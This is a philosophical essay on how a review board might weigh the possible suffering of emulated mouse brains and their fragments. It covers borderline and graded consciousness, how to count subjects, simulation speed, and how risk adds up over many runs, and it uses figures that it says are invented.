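- People may treat the being as conscious or as not conscious, as long as they stay consistent. Birch objects that a great deal would then depend on one arbitrary choice. He imagines a bird species that evolves human-level intelligence and develops its own concept of consciousness. The birds could permissibly decide that only brains like theirs count, and treat people as if they felt nothing.
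- People must treat the being exactly as if it were conscious wherever it might suffer. But someone who could save only one of two victims from torture would then have no reason to choose the one who is definitely conscious.
- People must treat the being as conscious, but the interests of definitely conscious beings always come first. Birch objects that under radical indeterminacy, this favours beings with brains like ours merely because their brains are like ours, and the intelligent birds could do the same to us.
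- People must treat the being as conscious, but give more weight to definitely conscious beings without always putting them first. This has the same problem, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to choose the weight.

Birch accepts that either of the last two principles might be adequate for mild indeterminacy. The step 3 model's partial workspace is a mild case, so giving the model less weight would reflect how much of a workspace it has, not what it is made of.

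### Whether indeterminacy makes consciousness irrelevant

In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), François Kammerer concludes, more radically, that consciousness can't be what separates beings that matter from beings that don't. He assumes that consciousness is physical and that introspection partly misrepresents it. The word "conscious" must then refer to whatever process actually accompanies people's introspective judgments. No other species will have exactly that process, and in many cases no fact will determine whether a similar process is similar enough to count as conscious. People could settle these cases only by deciding how to use the word, and Kammerer thinks that moral status can't depend on arbitrary decisions about words.

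In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Leonard Dung replies to Birch that only moderate indeterminacy follows. He points out that Birch's argument depends on type-B materialism. Other materialists think the concept of consciousness comes with beliefs about what conscious beings can do, for example that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it. These beliefs could help fix what "consciousness" refers to, much as the description "the clear liquid that freezes at 0°C" picks out water, whose chemistry then determines what else counts as water.

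Dung also argues that moral status has borderline cases on any plausible account. If it depended on having preferences or being rational, some beings would still be borderline cases. Ordinary duties have borderline cases too. If someone ought to give $10 a month to charity but not $1 million, there is probably no exact cent at which the duty ends.

Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers with a story about identical twins who both introduce themselves as "Bob". Someone who has only met one twin at a time believes that Bob is a single person, but this belief doesn't make the name refer to just one of them. Similarly, believing that consciousness is a single definite thing doesn't guarantee that it is. He adds that most ordinary beliefs about consciousness fit both the functional property and the neuronal one, and that the rest conflict. Many people doubt that a nation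 of people organised to work like a brain would be conscious, which suggests that neurons matter. Many also think someone would stay conscious if silicon chips gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that function is enough.

Both intuitions apply directly to emulations, so Kammerer's reply is strong on whether software can be conscious. It is weaker on half-built workspaces, where Dung seems right about borderline cases. A board that protected models according to their preferences instead of their experiences would face the same problem, because a partly built cortex has borderline preferences too.

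Dung also thinks that the moral importance of consciousness is more secure than type-B materialism, so if the two conflict, people should give up type-B materialism. Birch calls it wishful thinking to reject a theory of mind because its consequences are bleak. Dung's argument has some force if people have independent reasons to think that suffering matters because it is felt, as most do. But it can't show that there is a definite fact about whether emulations are conscious, since nothing in ethics requires one.

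### Settling borderline cases by decision

If the facts leave a case open, people could decide it. Chin (2015) defends a version of this for science in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*. Biologists disagree about what counts as a species, and Chin argues that different groups can legitimately choose different definitions to suit their research, as long as the evidence constrains them. Consciousness scientists could do the same when they find several overlapping natural categories in the creatures they study.

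Chin considers several objections to such decisions. One is that they would replace discovery with definitions. Another is that they would change the subject, because people would still ask whether a reclassified creature feels anything like what they feel. Chalmers thinks nobody can "define the mouse's experience into or out of existence". Chin maintains that careful decisions can meet these objections and are compatible with all the main theories of vagueness.

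Papineau is more pessimistic. By Chin's account, he thinks the concept of consciousness refers to nothing definite beyond human experience, so scientists can't discover whether octopuses or intelligent robots are conscious. He also denies that consciousness is the key to moral standing, so in his view, deciding whether to call a creature conscious wouldn't settle how to treat it.

Chin's proposal works better for research than for welfare. Two teams of scientists could both do good work even if only one defined consciousness so that it included the step 3 model. But a review board has to treat the model in one way, and needs a moral reason for its choice. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, suggests that people can sometimes resolve moral indeterminacy by agreement, because they can take on obligations and give up claims against each other, though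 he says there are important limits. An emulated mouse can't give up any claims, so a laboratory could use this method to commit itself to protecting borderline models but not to excuse itself from protecting them.

### Four rules for the step 3 model

Williams illustrates the options with an imaginary bower bird that values only the number of blue things in the world. It can make either one definitely blue object or two borderline blue ones. It should make the definitely blue one if borderline objects count for nothing, and the two borderline ones if they count in full. If each object counts to the degree that it is true that it is blue, the bird should make the two borderline ones when that degree is 0.6, since together they are worth 1.2, but the definitely blue one when it is 0.4, since the two are then worth only 0.8.

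In ordinary logic, valuing blue things is the same as valuing things of which it is true that they are blue. The two can differ only if borderline statements are neither simply true nor simply false. Similarly, the principle that suffering is bad doesn't settle how a board should treat borderline suffering.

*Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* applies the idea of part weight to pain. The method multiplies how bad a state would be if it were fully conscious by a number between 0 and 1 for how far it meets the condition of being conscious. If *w* is the weight the board gives to borderline cases, the count for a step 3 run is

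0.10 + 0.20 × *w*

The table shows the result under each rule. The last column uses the assumption, invented earlier, that a conscious run would contain the equivalent of ten minutes of severe pain.

| Rule for borderline cases | Weight (*w*) | Count per run | Expected severe pain per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 0.10 | 1 minute |
| Give them part weight | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2 minutes |
| Count them in full | 1 | 0.30 | 3 minutes |
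| Permit either, then stay consistent | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.30 | 1 or 3 minutes |

The choice of rule changes the result by at most a factor of three. The choice of weights for the theories matters more at the start of the programme, because it could change the column's probability more than twelvefold. But the rule can still change a decision. Suppose the laboratory could learn the same thing from an experiment that causes a living mouse 90 seconds of severe pain. The emulation is the kinder choice if the board ignores borderline cases, but the mouse experiment is kinder if the board gives them any weight above 0.25.

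### The case for each rule

The best reason to ignore borderline cases is that harm requires a victim, and it isn't true that a borderline model feels anything. Ignoring them would also keep the board from spending money or causing definite suffering to protect something that may have no experience at all. But this rule treats a model that narrowly misses being definitely conscious the same as a stone. It also brings back a dividing line, because if the board knew the workspace view was right, a model's count would stay at zero through thousands of joins and then jump to its full value where definite consciousness began.

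Counting borderline cases in full is simple, protects the model, and keeps a laboratory from using vagueness as an excuse. But it isn't always the cautious choice, because what counts as caution depends on which mistake people most want to avoid, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. In the living mouse example, counting in full would lead the laboratory to cause definite pain to avoid pain that might be only borderline. The rule also makes the harm counted jump from nothing to the full amount when a model first becomes a borderline case.

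Giving the harm partial weight avoids both jumps if the weight rises with the share of acceptable sharpenings on which the model is conscious. It also fits the common view that harming a borderline subject is worse than harming a stone but less bad than harming a definite subject. For a model in the middle of the borderline range, it gives the same 0.20 that an epistemicist would reach by treating the line as hidden, so a board unsure which theory of vagueness is right can still use it.

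Weighting a harm by how close a state is to being fully conscious requires a precise number. *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* questions whether a state can be a precise distance from being fully conscious, and whether there is a fact about how bad it would be if it were fully conscious. The second question is a serious problem for the mouse programme, because a half-built cortex could be a borderline case of severe pain or of mild discomfort. A weight of one half would measure only how close the state is to being fully conscious, so it wouldn't mean that the pain is half as strong.

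Permitting either choice fits best with the idea that there is no fact to get right. Williams defends this option by arguing that critics can't blame someone for choosing wrongly in a borderline case without taking a side on the unsettled question. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) describes such choices as capricious but binding on later ones, because someone who keeps changing their mind can end up definitely worse off.

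For example, suppose the laboratory has a model it knows to be borderline, and running it would cause ten minutes of severe pain if the model feels anything. On Monday the laboratory counts that pain in full, so it cancels a planned run and instead does an experiment that causes a living mouse four minutes of pain. On Tuesday it counts a run as painless, so it runs the model instead of doing a planned experiment that would have caused a living mouse two minutes of pain. Over the two days it has run the model once and caused four minutes of definite pain. If it had kept to its original plans, it would have run the model once and caused only two minutes, which is better whether or not the model feels anything.

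Even if it had to choose consistently, the laboratory would have an obvious interest in choosing zero, so the board should make the choice. Williams also thinks a good person avoids such arbitrary choices when there is a definitely permissible alternative. If a smaller model that definitely feels nothing would answer the same scientific question, the laboratory should use it. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for indeterminate choices. Bales, in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, argues that a counterexample defeats two existing rules, including Williams's, and proposes two alternatives.

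For step 3, part weight seems the best default, provided the board checks whether its decision would change at weights of 0 and 1. The case for part weight is weaker at step 4 if Birch's radical indeterminacy is right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the board gives a 0.30 chance that the finished mouse is definitely conscious, a 0.40 chance that its status is indeterminate because it is software, and a 0.30 chance that it definitely feels nothing. The count is 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, depending on whether the board gives the indeterminate part no weight, half weight or full weight. Half weight would discount the mouse's pain only because chips do what neurons do in a living mouse. Anyone who would object to intelligent birds discounting human pain for a similar reason should lean towards 0.70.

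## Counting harm when experience comes in degrees

The board used its invented figure of ten minutes of severe pain for every conscious run, whether the model was a single column or a whole mouse. If consciousness comes in degrees, this may exaggerate the column's suffering. A column could be definitely conscious, not a borderline case, but much less conscious than a mouse. To discount its suffering for that reason, the board has to know what a less conscious model has less of.

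### Whether one system can be more conscious than another

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that coma, deep sleep, drowsiness and wakefulness don't fall on a single scale, though doctors often treat them as if they do. In their view, a creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and it either has one or doesn't. A sighted person is conscious of more things than a blind person, but isn't more conscious. They also argued that states such as sleep and sedation differ in several ways at once, including what can enter a person's experience and what the person can do with it. For example, someone dreaming may see vivid scenes but be unable to reason about them, while someone drowsy may notice little but act on it sensibly, so neither state is simply higher than the other.

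The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* supports a similar conclusion with the example of a patient on a hospital trolley as an anaesthetic takes effect. The patient is only partly awake, but being partly awake definitely feels like something.

Consciousness could have a sharp start and still come in degrees, like the light on a dimmer switch. It could also come in degrees even if some conscious states can't be ranked against each other. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether a person with asthma is healthier than a person with a bad back, but each is healthier than someone who has both conditions.

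Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works as what linguists call a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet". Any amount of water makes a towel wet, but one towel can still be wetter than another. "Tall" works differently, because having some height isn't enough to make a person tall. If "conscious" is like "wet", the sceptics are right that the faintest experience is enough for consciousness, but wrong to conclude that nothing can be more conscious than anything else.

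How people use a word doesn't settle whether the thing it names varies. In *Does sentience come in degrees?*, the philosopher Andrew Lee (2020) thought the key question was whether there can be larger and smaller amounts of consciousness, as there can be of light. Lee thought at the time that the answer depended on unsolved problems about how experiences are structured, and advised researchers to talk directly about properties such as the intensity or complexity of an experience.

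Three years later, Lee was more favourable to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the most prominent objections to this idea fail, and analyses what a varying property would have to be like to count as degrees of consciousness. Lee then applies the analysis to particular theories and concludes that most of them imply that consciousness comes in degrees, though whether it does ultimately depends on which theory is right.

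This analysis is needed because a theory can require enough of something without implying that more of it means more consciousness. A fairground ride may have a minimum height, but being well above it doesn't make someone more entitled to ride. A workspace theorist could hold that a broadcast must reach enough of the cortex and that reaching further doesn't make an animal more conscious. So the board can't assume that the step 4 model is more conscious than the step 3 model just because it has more of what some theory requires.

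### What a fragment might have less of

Even if a fragment is less conscious than a mouse, the board still has to work out whether it would suffer less. Several things could be smaller in a fragment:

- **Degree of consciousness:** how conscious the system is overall, if there is such a quantity.
- **Intensity:** how strongly a pain hurts.
- **Richness:** how many things the system experiences at once, and in how much detail.
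- **Felt duration:** how long an experience seems to last.
- **Number of subjects:** how many separate points of view the system contains.

Less consciousness need not mean less pain. A man with toothache who lies in a dark, silent room experiences much less than he would on a busy street, but his tooth hurts at least as much. A woman waking up after an operation may be barely aware of where she is and still be in agony. A good painkiller can also leave someone wide awake and comfortable.

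Richness can still matter to some kinds of suffering. Someone who puts both arms in ice water probably feels more discomfort than someone who puts in one, even if the cold is equally intense at every point. The step 2 model covers one patch of whisker cortex, so it has less of a body in which to feel pain. But this justifies only a limited discount, because pain in a very small part of the body, such as a tooth, can be severe.

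It is harder to know how to account for the degree of consciousness itself. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Mind and Value*, includes the question of whether one of two equally intense pains could be less bad because it is less conscious. Suppose two mice have equally intense pains but one mouse is half as conscious. If its pain feels milder, the pain is less intense after all, and the board would count the difference twice by also discounting for consciousness. If its pain feels the same, it isn't obvious why it should matter less. One possible answer is that there could be less of the same pain, as when one mouse is hurting instead of two.

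### Copies and fractions of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, develops this idea most fully. He asks whether two brains in exactly the same painful state have two pains or only one, and argues that there are two. Otherwise, copying a brain in agony would not make anything worse. He adds that if the universe is infinite, as he thought the cosmological evidence suggested, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause additional pain if copies added none.

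Bostrom then assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines engineers turning one such computer into two by splitting its wires and components lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. If they double only single logic gates, and the signals from each pair merge before the next operation, there is still one experience, because one gate is far too simple to feel anything. As they extend the separate stretches of circuitry, one of them eventually becomes large enough to produce an experience by itself. If it stays separate for long enough, it adds a second copy of that part of the experience.

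He reaches a stranger result with a computer built from unreliable parts. One of its components is an AND gate, which should output 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise output 0. The case works like this:

1. If every gate is right 100% of the time, the computer runs the program and there is one full experience.
2. If every gate is right only 99% of the time, a run with a thousand gate operations has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no errors. Suppose the computer gets lucky and passes through exactly the same states as a perfect one.
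3. If every gate is right only 50% of the time, its output is a coin toss that has nothing to do with its inputs. With fantastic luck the computer could still pass through the same states. But Bostrom thinks it would only be mimicking the program, so there would be no experience.
4. Between these extremes, no part of the experience should disappear before the others, because all the gates are equally unreliable. It is also implausible that the whole experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability.
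5. So the quantity of the experience must shrink gradually while the way it feels stays the same.

Bostrom mentions 0.85 of a mind as a possible result but gives no formula. If the quantity of experience fell linearly from 1 at perfect reliability to 0 at chance, gates that were right 92.5% of the time would give 0.85 of a mind. The subject would not notice the reduction, and a pain that fell in quantity from 1 unit to 0.3 would hurt exactly as it did before.

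Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who thinks the right sequence of physical states is enough for experience will say that even the coin-tossing computer has a full experience whenever its tosses happen to produce that sequence. Bostrom recognises that step 4 can also lead to a different conclusion, because it might be indeterminate whether an unreliable computer is running the program at all. He suggests that fractions could then make the idea of a mind more precise.

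This argument gives the mouse laboratory no reason to discount a column. The fraction depends on the hardware, and Bostrom considers ordinary chips reliable enough to count as definitely running their programs. Any experience the column has would therefore exist in full, as would any experience the whole mouse has. The argument about copies could even raise the estimate, because running two complete copies of a model side by side to catch hardware errors would double the expected harm.

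### How many subjects a model contains

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) extend the idea of fractions from experiences to subjects. They use "subject" to mean a set of experiences that someone has together, such as tasting cake while feeling the warmth of tea. They argue that if consciousness depends on complicated physical processes, the number of subjects in a system need not be a definite whole number.

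Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an indeterminate number of subjects from an intermediate one. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 produces no subject and one of size 2,000 produces exactly one. A workspace of size 1,300 might be a borderline case, or it might definitely produce an intermediate amount, such as 0.3 of a subject if the amount rises linearly with size. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that philosophers accept indeterminacy more readily than fractions, and they admit it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They defend only the claim that at least one of the two is possible.

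Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. The whole network might be one subject if the connections are dense enough, or 201 if they are sparse. If it is somewhere in between, calling it 101 subjects would be misleading, because that suggests something like 101 separate people. Minds could also overlap. If two alien brains shared only the faint sound of a distant motor, they would plausibly be two subjects. If they shared a million experiences and differed only in that one saw a green dot and the other a red dot, they would plausibly be one slightly divided subject. If the brains slowly fused, they would move from the first case to the second, and in the middle there might be neither one subject nor two.

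The mouse programme joins circuits in the same way, so the number of subjects could fall as the model grows. Forty patches of cortex running separately might be forty subjects, and the finished step 3 model might be one. A complete brain might also contain conscious subsystems whose experiences the animal itself can't access. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined this idea in their work on comparing species and recommended against acting on it for now.

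### Fast and slow runs

Emulations rarely run at the speed of a living brain. The Fudan model ran at 1/120th of real speed, so an hour of simulated time takes five days. Much faster hardware might simulate the same hour in a second. The board measures pain in simulated time, so it treats the two runs as equally bad.

This fits the common view that what matters is how long a pain seems to last. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against that view by asking what felt duration consists of. On one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to events around them, which would explain why people report slow motion during car crashes. Mogensen grants that thoughts can change how intense a pain is. But if the intensity stays the same, he sees no reason why faster thoughts should make the pain worse.

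On another theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more frames per second. In the working-paper version of *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) considers how extra frames could make a steady pain worse. If there are moments of unconsciousness between frames, more frames would fill more of the time with pain. But this effect has a limit. If each frame and each gap lasted 40 milliseconds, filling all the gaps could only double the pain. And on this account, the pain would be worse because the animal spent more clock time in pain, not because the pain felt longer.

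The best argument for counting harm in simulated time is a thought experiment. Suppose scientists record all of a woman's neural activity from birth to death, then replay it in simulations that take anything from less than an hour to several decades. If software can be conscious, each simulated life feels exactly the same, so many people think each contains the same amount of happiness and suffering. Mogensen replies that even if they are right, how bad a pain is might depend on some deeper property that identical computations share, rather than on how long the pain feels.

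This reply doesn't threaten the board's method. If two runs of the same computation contain equal suffering, for whatever reason, simulated time is still a good way to compare them. The method would fail only if clock time mattered in itself. Mogensen thinks that view is more plausible than it looks, though he doesn't argue for it directly. If it is right, a run at 1/120th speed is 120 times worse than the same run in real time. A board that gave this view a 10% chance should multiply the expected harm of such a run by about 13. So the board should use simulated time but look again at very slow runs. Speed is no reason to discount fragments in particular, since a column can run as slowly as a whole brain.

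### Weights for the four steps

The board can now give each step a weight, which is the harm it would expect from a run if the model were conscious, as a share of the harm in a conscious run of the whole mouse. Multiplying the weight by the probability of experience gives the expected harm. The table uses the probabilities from the four views, and both these and the weights are invented. The last two columns still assume ten minutes of severe pain, but only for a conscious run of the whole mouse.

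| Step | Probability of experience | Weight | Expected cost per run, in conscious whole-mouse runs | Expected severe pain | Expected severe pain if every weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.06 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

A whole-mouse run has the same expected harm as 5,000 column runs if the board uses these weights, but only 50 if it sets every weight to 1.

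The best justification for giving the early models low weights is that they may have no way of feeling bad. If the board thinks a conscious column has a 1% chance of suffering as much as a mouse, and otherwise doesn't suffer, the weight is 0.01. For step 2, a 20% chance of suffering half as much as a mouse would give 0.1. For step 3, a weight of 0.5 would suit a board that was unsure whether the cortex can produce suffering without the brainstem. The weights in the table already include the chance that a conscious model wouldn't suffer, so multiplying by that chance again would count it twice.

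Graded protection has some precedent. Birch (2018), in *Degrees of sentience?*, discusses the reasonable views that zebrafish larvae deserve some protection if they are sentient and that researchers should use them in place of adult fish. He argues that holding both views requires a framework for assigning degrees of protection. The laboratory is in a similar position if it wants to protect its early models but still use them in preference to the finished mouse.

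Brain size alone is a worse justification. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* contrasts a common intuition, that an elephant's suffering matters more than an ant's, with the standard view among animal-rights philosophers that equal pain deserves equal weight whatever the animal's size. These views conflict only if the ant's pain is as strong as the elephant's, and nobody knows how to check. A commentary on Medical Xpress (2014) suggests that experiences may become less intense as brains gain more kinds of sensation and thought, so that the simplest brains feel most strongly. This is speculation, but it shows that a smaller brain doesn't have to mean weaker pain.

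A board can therefore reasonably set every weight to 1. A conscious fragment in pain might suffer as much as a mouse in pain, or even more, because it would have little else to attend to. The board has already allowed for the fragment's simplicity by giving it a low probability of experience. Unless the board can say what else the fragment has less of, a further discount may count the same doubt twice.

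Justifying a low weight also takes more confidence than it seems to. If the board thought there was even a 5% chance that a conscious column would suffer as much as a mouse, the weight would have to be at least 0.05, five times the figure in the table. A board evenly split between weights of 0.01 and 1 should use the average, about 0.5. That average depends on the unit, however. If the board used column pain as its unit instead, a mouse's pain would be worth either 100 column pains or one, about 50 on average, and the column's weight would be 0.02. The board should keep mouse pain as its unit because it has to compare its models with living mice, and because people have some evidence about how badly mice suffer and none about columns.

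Setting every weight to 1, like counting borderline cases in full, isn't always the cautious choice, but it is still a better starting point than basing weights on size. The board can lower a weight when it has a specific reason, such as the lack of any process that would make an experience unpleasant.

The number of subjects also affects the result. The step 3 model has about as many neurons as forty step 2 patches. If the laboratory ran forty patches at once without joining them, any that were conscious would be separate subjects. By the table's figures, their total expected harm would be 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the joined model. Joining the patches would then reduce the expected harm, even though it makes experience more likely.

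By the same figures, forty conscious patches would together suffer four times as much as a whole mouse. This is possible, because a patch running alone might feel something it wouldn't feel as part of a larger brain. A board that thought the patches together couldn't suffer more than the joined model would have to cut the step 2 weight from 0.1 to 0.0125.

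## Adding up the risk over many runs

The board estimates that one run of the cortical column carries a five-thousandth of the welfare risk of one run of the whole mouse. But modellers tune small models by trial and error, changing a setting, running the model and comparing it with recordings, so the column may run many thousands of times before the laboratory has a complete mouse to run. To judge the programme, the board needs to add up the risk over all the runs.

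### The total for the mouse programme

The unit of harm is one hour of a whole mouse's distress. The example assumes that every run lasts one hour of simulated time and, to keep the sum simple, that anything a model feels is unpleasant. A conscious run of the whole mouse therefore counts as one unit, and the harm weights give the harm of a conscious fragment's run relative to that. The board counts borderline cases in full, so the step 3 model keeps its probability of 0.30. All the figures in the table are invented.

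| Step | Runs | Cost per run, with harm weights | Total | Cost per run, every weight 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All | 105,210 | | 95 | | 1,565 |

The run counts are roughly what a laboratory would end up with if it spread its computing fairly evenly across the steps. If the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, the column's 100,000 runs use about as much as the whole mouse's ten (650 million neuron-hours against 700 million), and the two middle steps use two to three times that amount.

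Fragments make up 90 of the 95 units. The whole mouse, the model most people would worry about, accounts for about 5% of the total with the harm weights and 0.3% without them. The fragment that contributes most is the patch of cortex and thalamus at step 2 when the weights are included, with more than half of the total, and the column when they are not, with nearly two thirds.

The rule for borderline cases has a modest effect. If the board ignored those cases, step 3 would add 10 units instead of 30 and the total would fall to 75. The column's probability matters far more. The board could defend any value from one in a million to 0.125, which is what weighting the four views equally would give. With a harm weight of 1, the column's 100,000 runs would then add anywhere from 0.1 to 12,500 units. So the total is not much use as a forecast, but it shows the board which of its guesses the result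 depends on.

### Independent and shared uncertainty

The total doesn't show how the harm is likely to be distributed. Suppose the laboratory runs a column 100 times and gives each run a 0.01 chance of involving experience. How likely is it that at least one run does?

The risk over many runs depends on why each run is risky. Suppose a shopkeeper has 100 tins of soup, each with a 1% chance of being bad. If tins go bad only because of dents, and each tin is dented independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one is bad (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the only danger is that the cannery undercooked the whole batch, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are bad and a 99% chance that none are.

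The expected number of bad tins is one in both cases, because each tin adds 0.01 to the average however the risks are connected. But the connection greatly affects what the shopkeeper should prepare for. If the risk comes from dents, there is a 92% chance of two bad tins or fewer. If it comes from an undercooked batch, the shopkeeper will never find exactly one bad tin.

Copies of one fragment are much more like the undercooked batch. The column's 0.01 is the product of a 0.5 chance that software can be conscious and a 0.02 chance that local recurrence is enough for experience. Whether these claims are true doesn't change from one run to the next, so if both are true, every run of a column with enough recurrence is conscious, and otherwise none is.

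Runs differ in ways that might matter. Some start from the recorded activity of an awake mouse and others from silence, and while the modellers are still tuning the column, many settings will make its activity die out at once. Suppose the chance that columns can be conscious at all is 0.02, and that if they can, only half the runs reach a state active enough for experience. Each run then has a 0.01 chance of being conscious, and the expected number of conscious runs in 100 is one. But the chance that at least one run is conscious is almost exactly 2%, far below the 63% it would be if the runs were independent. However much the runs vary, this chance can't exceed the chance that columns can be conscious at all.

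The same doubts also link the four steps. On the board's assumptions, if local recurrence is enough for experience, the larger models are conscious too, because they also contain it. The programme as a whole therefore has only five possible outcomes:

| What turns out to be true | Probability | Steps with conscious runs | Cost with harm weights | Cost with every weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software cannot be conscious | 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 |
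| It can, and experience needs brainstem systems | 0.20 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| It can, and experience needs a global workspace | 0.20 | 3 and 4 | 110 | 210 |
| It can, and experience needs loops between cortex and thalamus | 0.09 | 2 to 4 | 610 | 5,210 |
| It can, and local recurrence is enough | 0.01 | All | 1,610 | 105,210 |

Multiplying each outcome's harm by its probability and adding the results gives 95 and 1,565 again. But no single outcome does 95 units of harm. There is an even chance that the programme does no harm, and a 10% chance that it does at least six times the average. With every weight set to 1, two thirds of the expected harm comes from the outcome in the last row, which has a 1% probability.

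The last run adds as much expected harm as the first, because if columns are conscious, it causes one more hour of distress. A board that looked only at the chance of harming anything would make a serious mistake. The chance that the programme ever includes a conscious column is 1% after one run and still 1% after 100,000, so every run after the first would seem to add no harm.

Shared uncertainty also makes research more valuable. Because the runs are either all conscious or all not, a good experiment on whether local recurrence is enough for experience would bear on all 100,000, and it would be most useful before the laboratory had done them. If each run had an independent chance of being conscious, learning about one would reveal nothing about the next.

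Expected welfare cost doesn't distinguish between the two patterns, so people who agree about the expected harm can still disagree about which pattern is worse. Independent risks almost guarantee some harm but make a very large amount unlikely, so someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster will prefer them. Someone who mainly wants to avoid causing any harm will prefer the shared risk, which has a 99% chance of no harm.

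### Repeating a borderline run

Vagueness about whether a model is conscious behaves like uncertainty shared by all its runs. Suppose the finished step 3 model is a borderline case, so that half of the acceptable sharpenings of "conscious" count it as conscious, and the laboratory runs it 200 times in exactly the same way. No acceptable sharpening could count one run as conscious and another as not, because the runs are identical. All 200 runs are therefore conscious on half the sharpenings and none are on the other half, so it would be a mistake to conclude that about 100 are conscious.

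A board that treated the one half as an ordinary independent chance would make a worse mistake. It would calculate a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten runs was conscious, and conclude that the laboratory had almost certainly made something suffer. But repeating a borderline run only produces more borderline cases, just as putting ten identical borderline bald men in a room doesn't make it almost certain that one of them is bald.

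Identical runs have the same status whether vagueness is a matter of ignorance or of degree. Epistemicists think there is a hidden line between conscious and unconscious systems, but identical runs would fall on the same side of it. People who think truth comes in degrees would give every run the same degree. Under part weight, with each run weighted at one half, the board would count 200 runs as 100. That number measures how much the runs matter together and isn't an estimate of how many were conscious.

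If the runs aren't identical, some can be conscious and others not on the same sharpening. Suppose the touches to the whisker vary in strength, so that activity reaches between 40% and 60% of the cortex, with the 200 runs spread evenly across that range. On a sharpening that requires activity to reach 45% of the cortex, 150 of the runs are conscious. The number falls to 100 if the threshold is 50%, and to 50 if it is 55%. The runs still aren't independent, because any sharpening that counts one run as conscious also counts every run with stronger activity.

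Research could in principle settle both whether software can be conscious and whether local recurrence is enough for experience, and so move the shared 1% close to 0 or 100%. But if the step 3 model is a true borderline case, no experiment on it will do the same.

### Why small amounts still count

Under the harm weights, each column run counts as a ten-thousandth of a unit of harm, so a reviewer who looked at the runs one by one could approve them all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument against judging small harms separately. He imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first each torturer works on one victim, turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims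 end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as before. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if nobody could notice its individual effect. If columns can suffer, a modeller in the mouse programme who runs the column once more is in a similar position to a torturer who presses the button.

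That proviso matters because the victims in Parfit's best-known examples are certainly in pain, while the column may feel nothing. But he also says that people can usually ignore a very small chance of harm, except when they will take it very many times or when it could affect a very large number of people. The first exception applies to independent risks, because taking the chance many times makes harm likely. The second applies to shared risks, because harm stays unlikely but the number of possible victims grows with every run. So the argument still holds when the uncertainty is shared.

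Adding up the risk shows only that the board can't dismiss the runs one at a time. It doesn't show that the column's 0.01 is the right probability, and a sum of 100,000 poorly founded numbers is no better founded than one of them. Whether the board may dismiss the whole batch because the shared probability is so low depends on whether there is a cut-off below which probabilities stop counting.

### Earlier sums of improbable subjects

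Researchers at Rethink Priorities have already tried a sum of this kind, for living brains. They examined the hypothesis that a brain contains conscious subsystems whose experiences the person or animal can't access or report. One argument for it goes like this:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they ran on their own.
2. If a part would be conscious on its own, it is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
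3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

Even an unlikely hypothesis can matter if it involves enough subsystems. A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's, so if every 220 million neurons (one chicken brain) made up a subject, a person would contain around 400 subjects. With the researchers' illustrative probability of 0.2 for each premise, there is a 4% chance of 400 subjects and a 96% chance of just one, which averages about 17. The uncertainty is again shared, because the subsystems are either all subjects or not subjects at all. The most likely number of subjects is still one by far.

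The expected number of subjects is higher if smaller subsystems can be conscious. With 10,000 neurons per subject, a probability of 0.2 for each premise, and a probability of 0.2 that subsystems of that size are conscious, the expected number is about 69,000 subjects per person and 177 per chicken.

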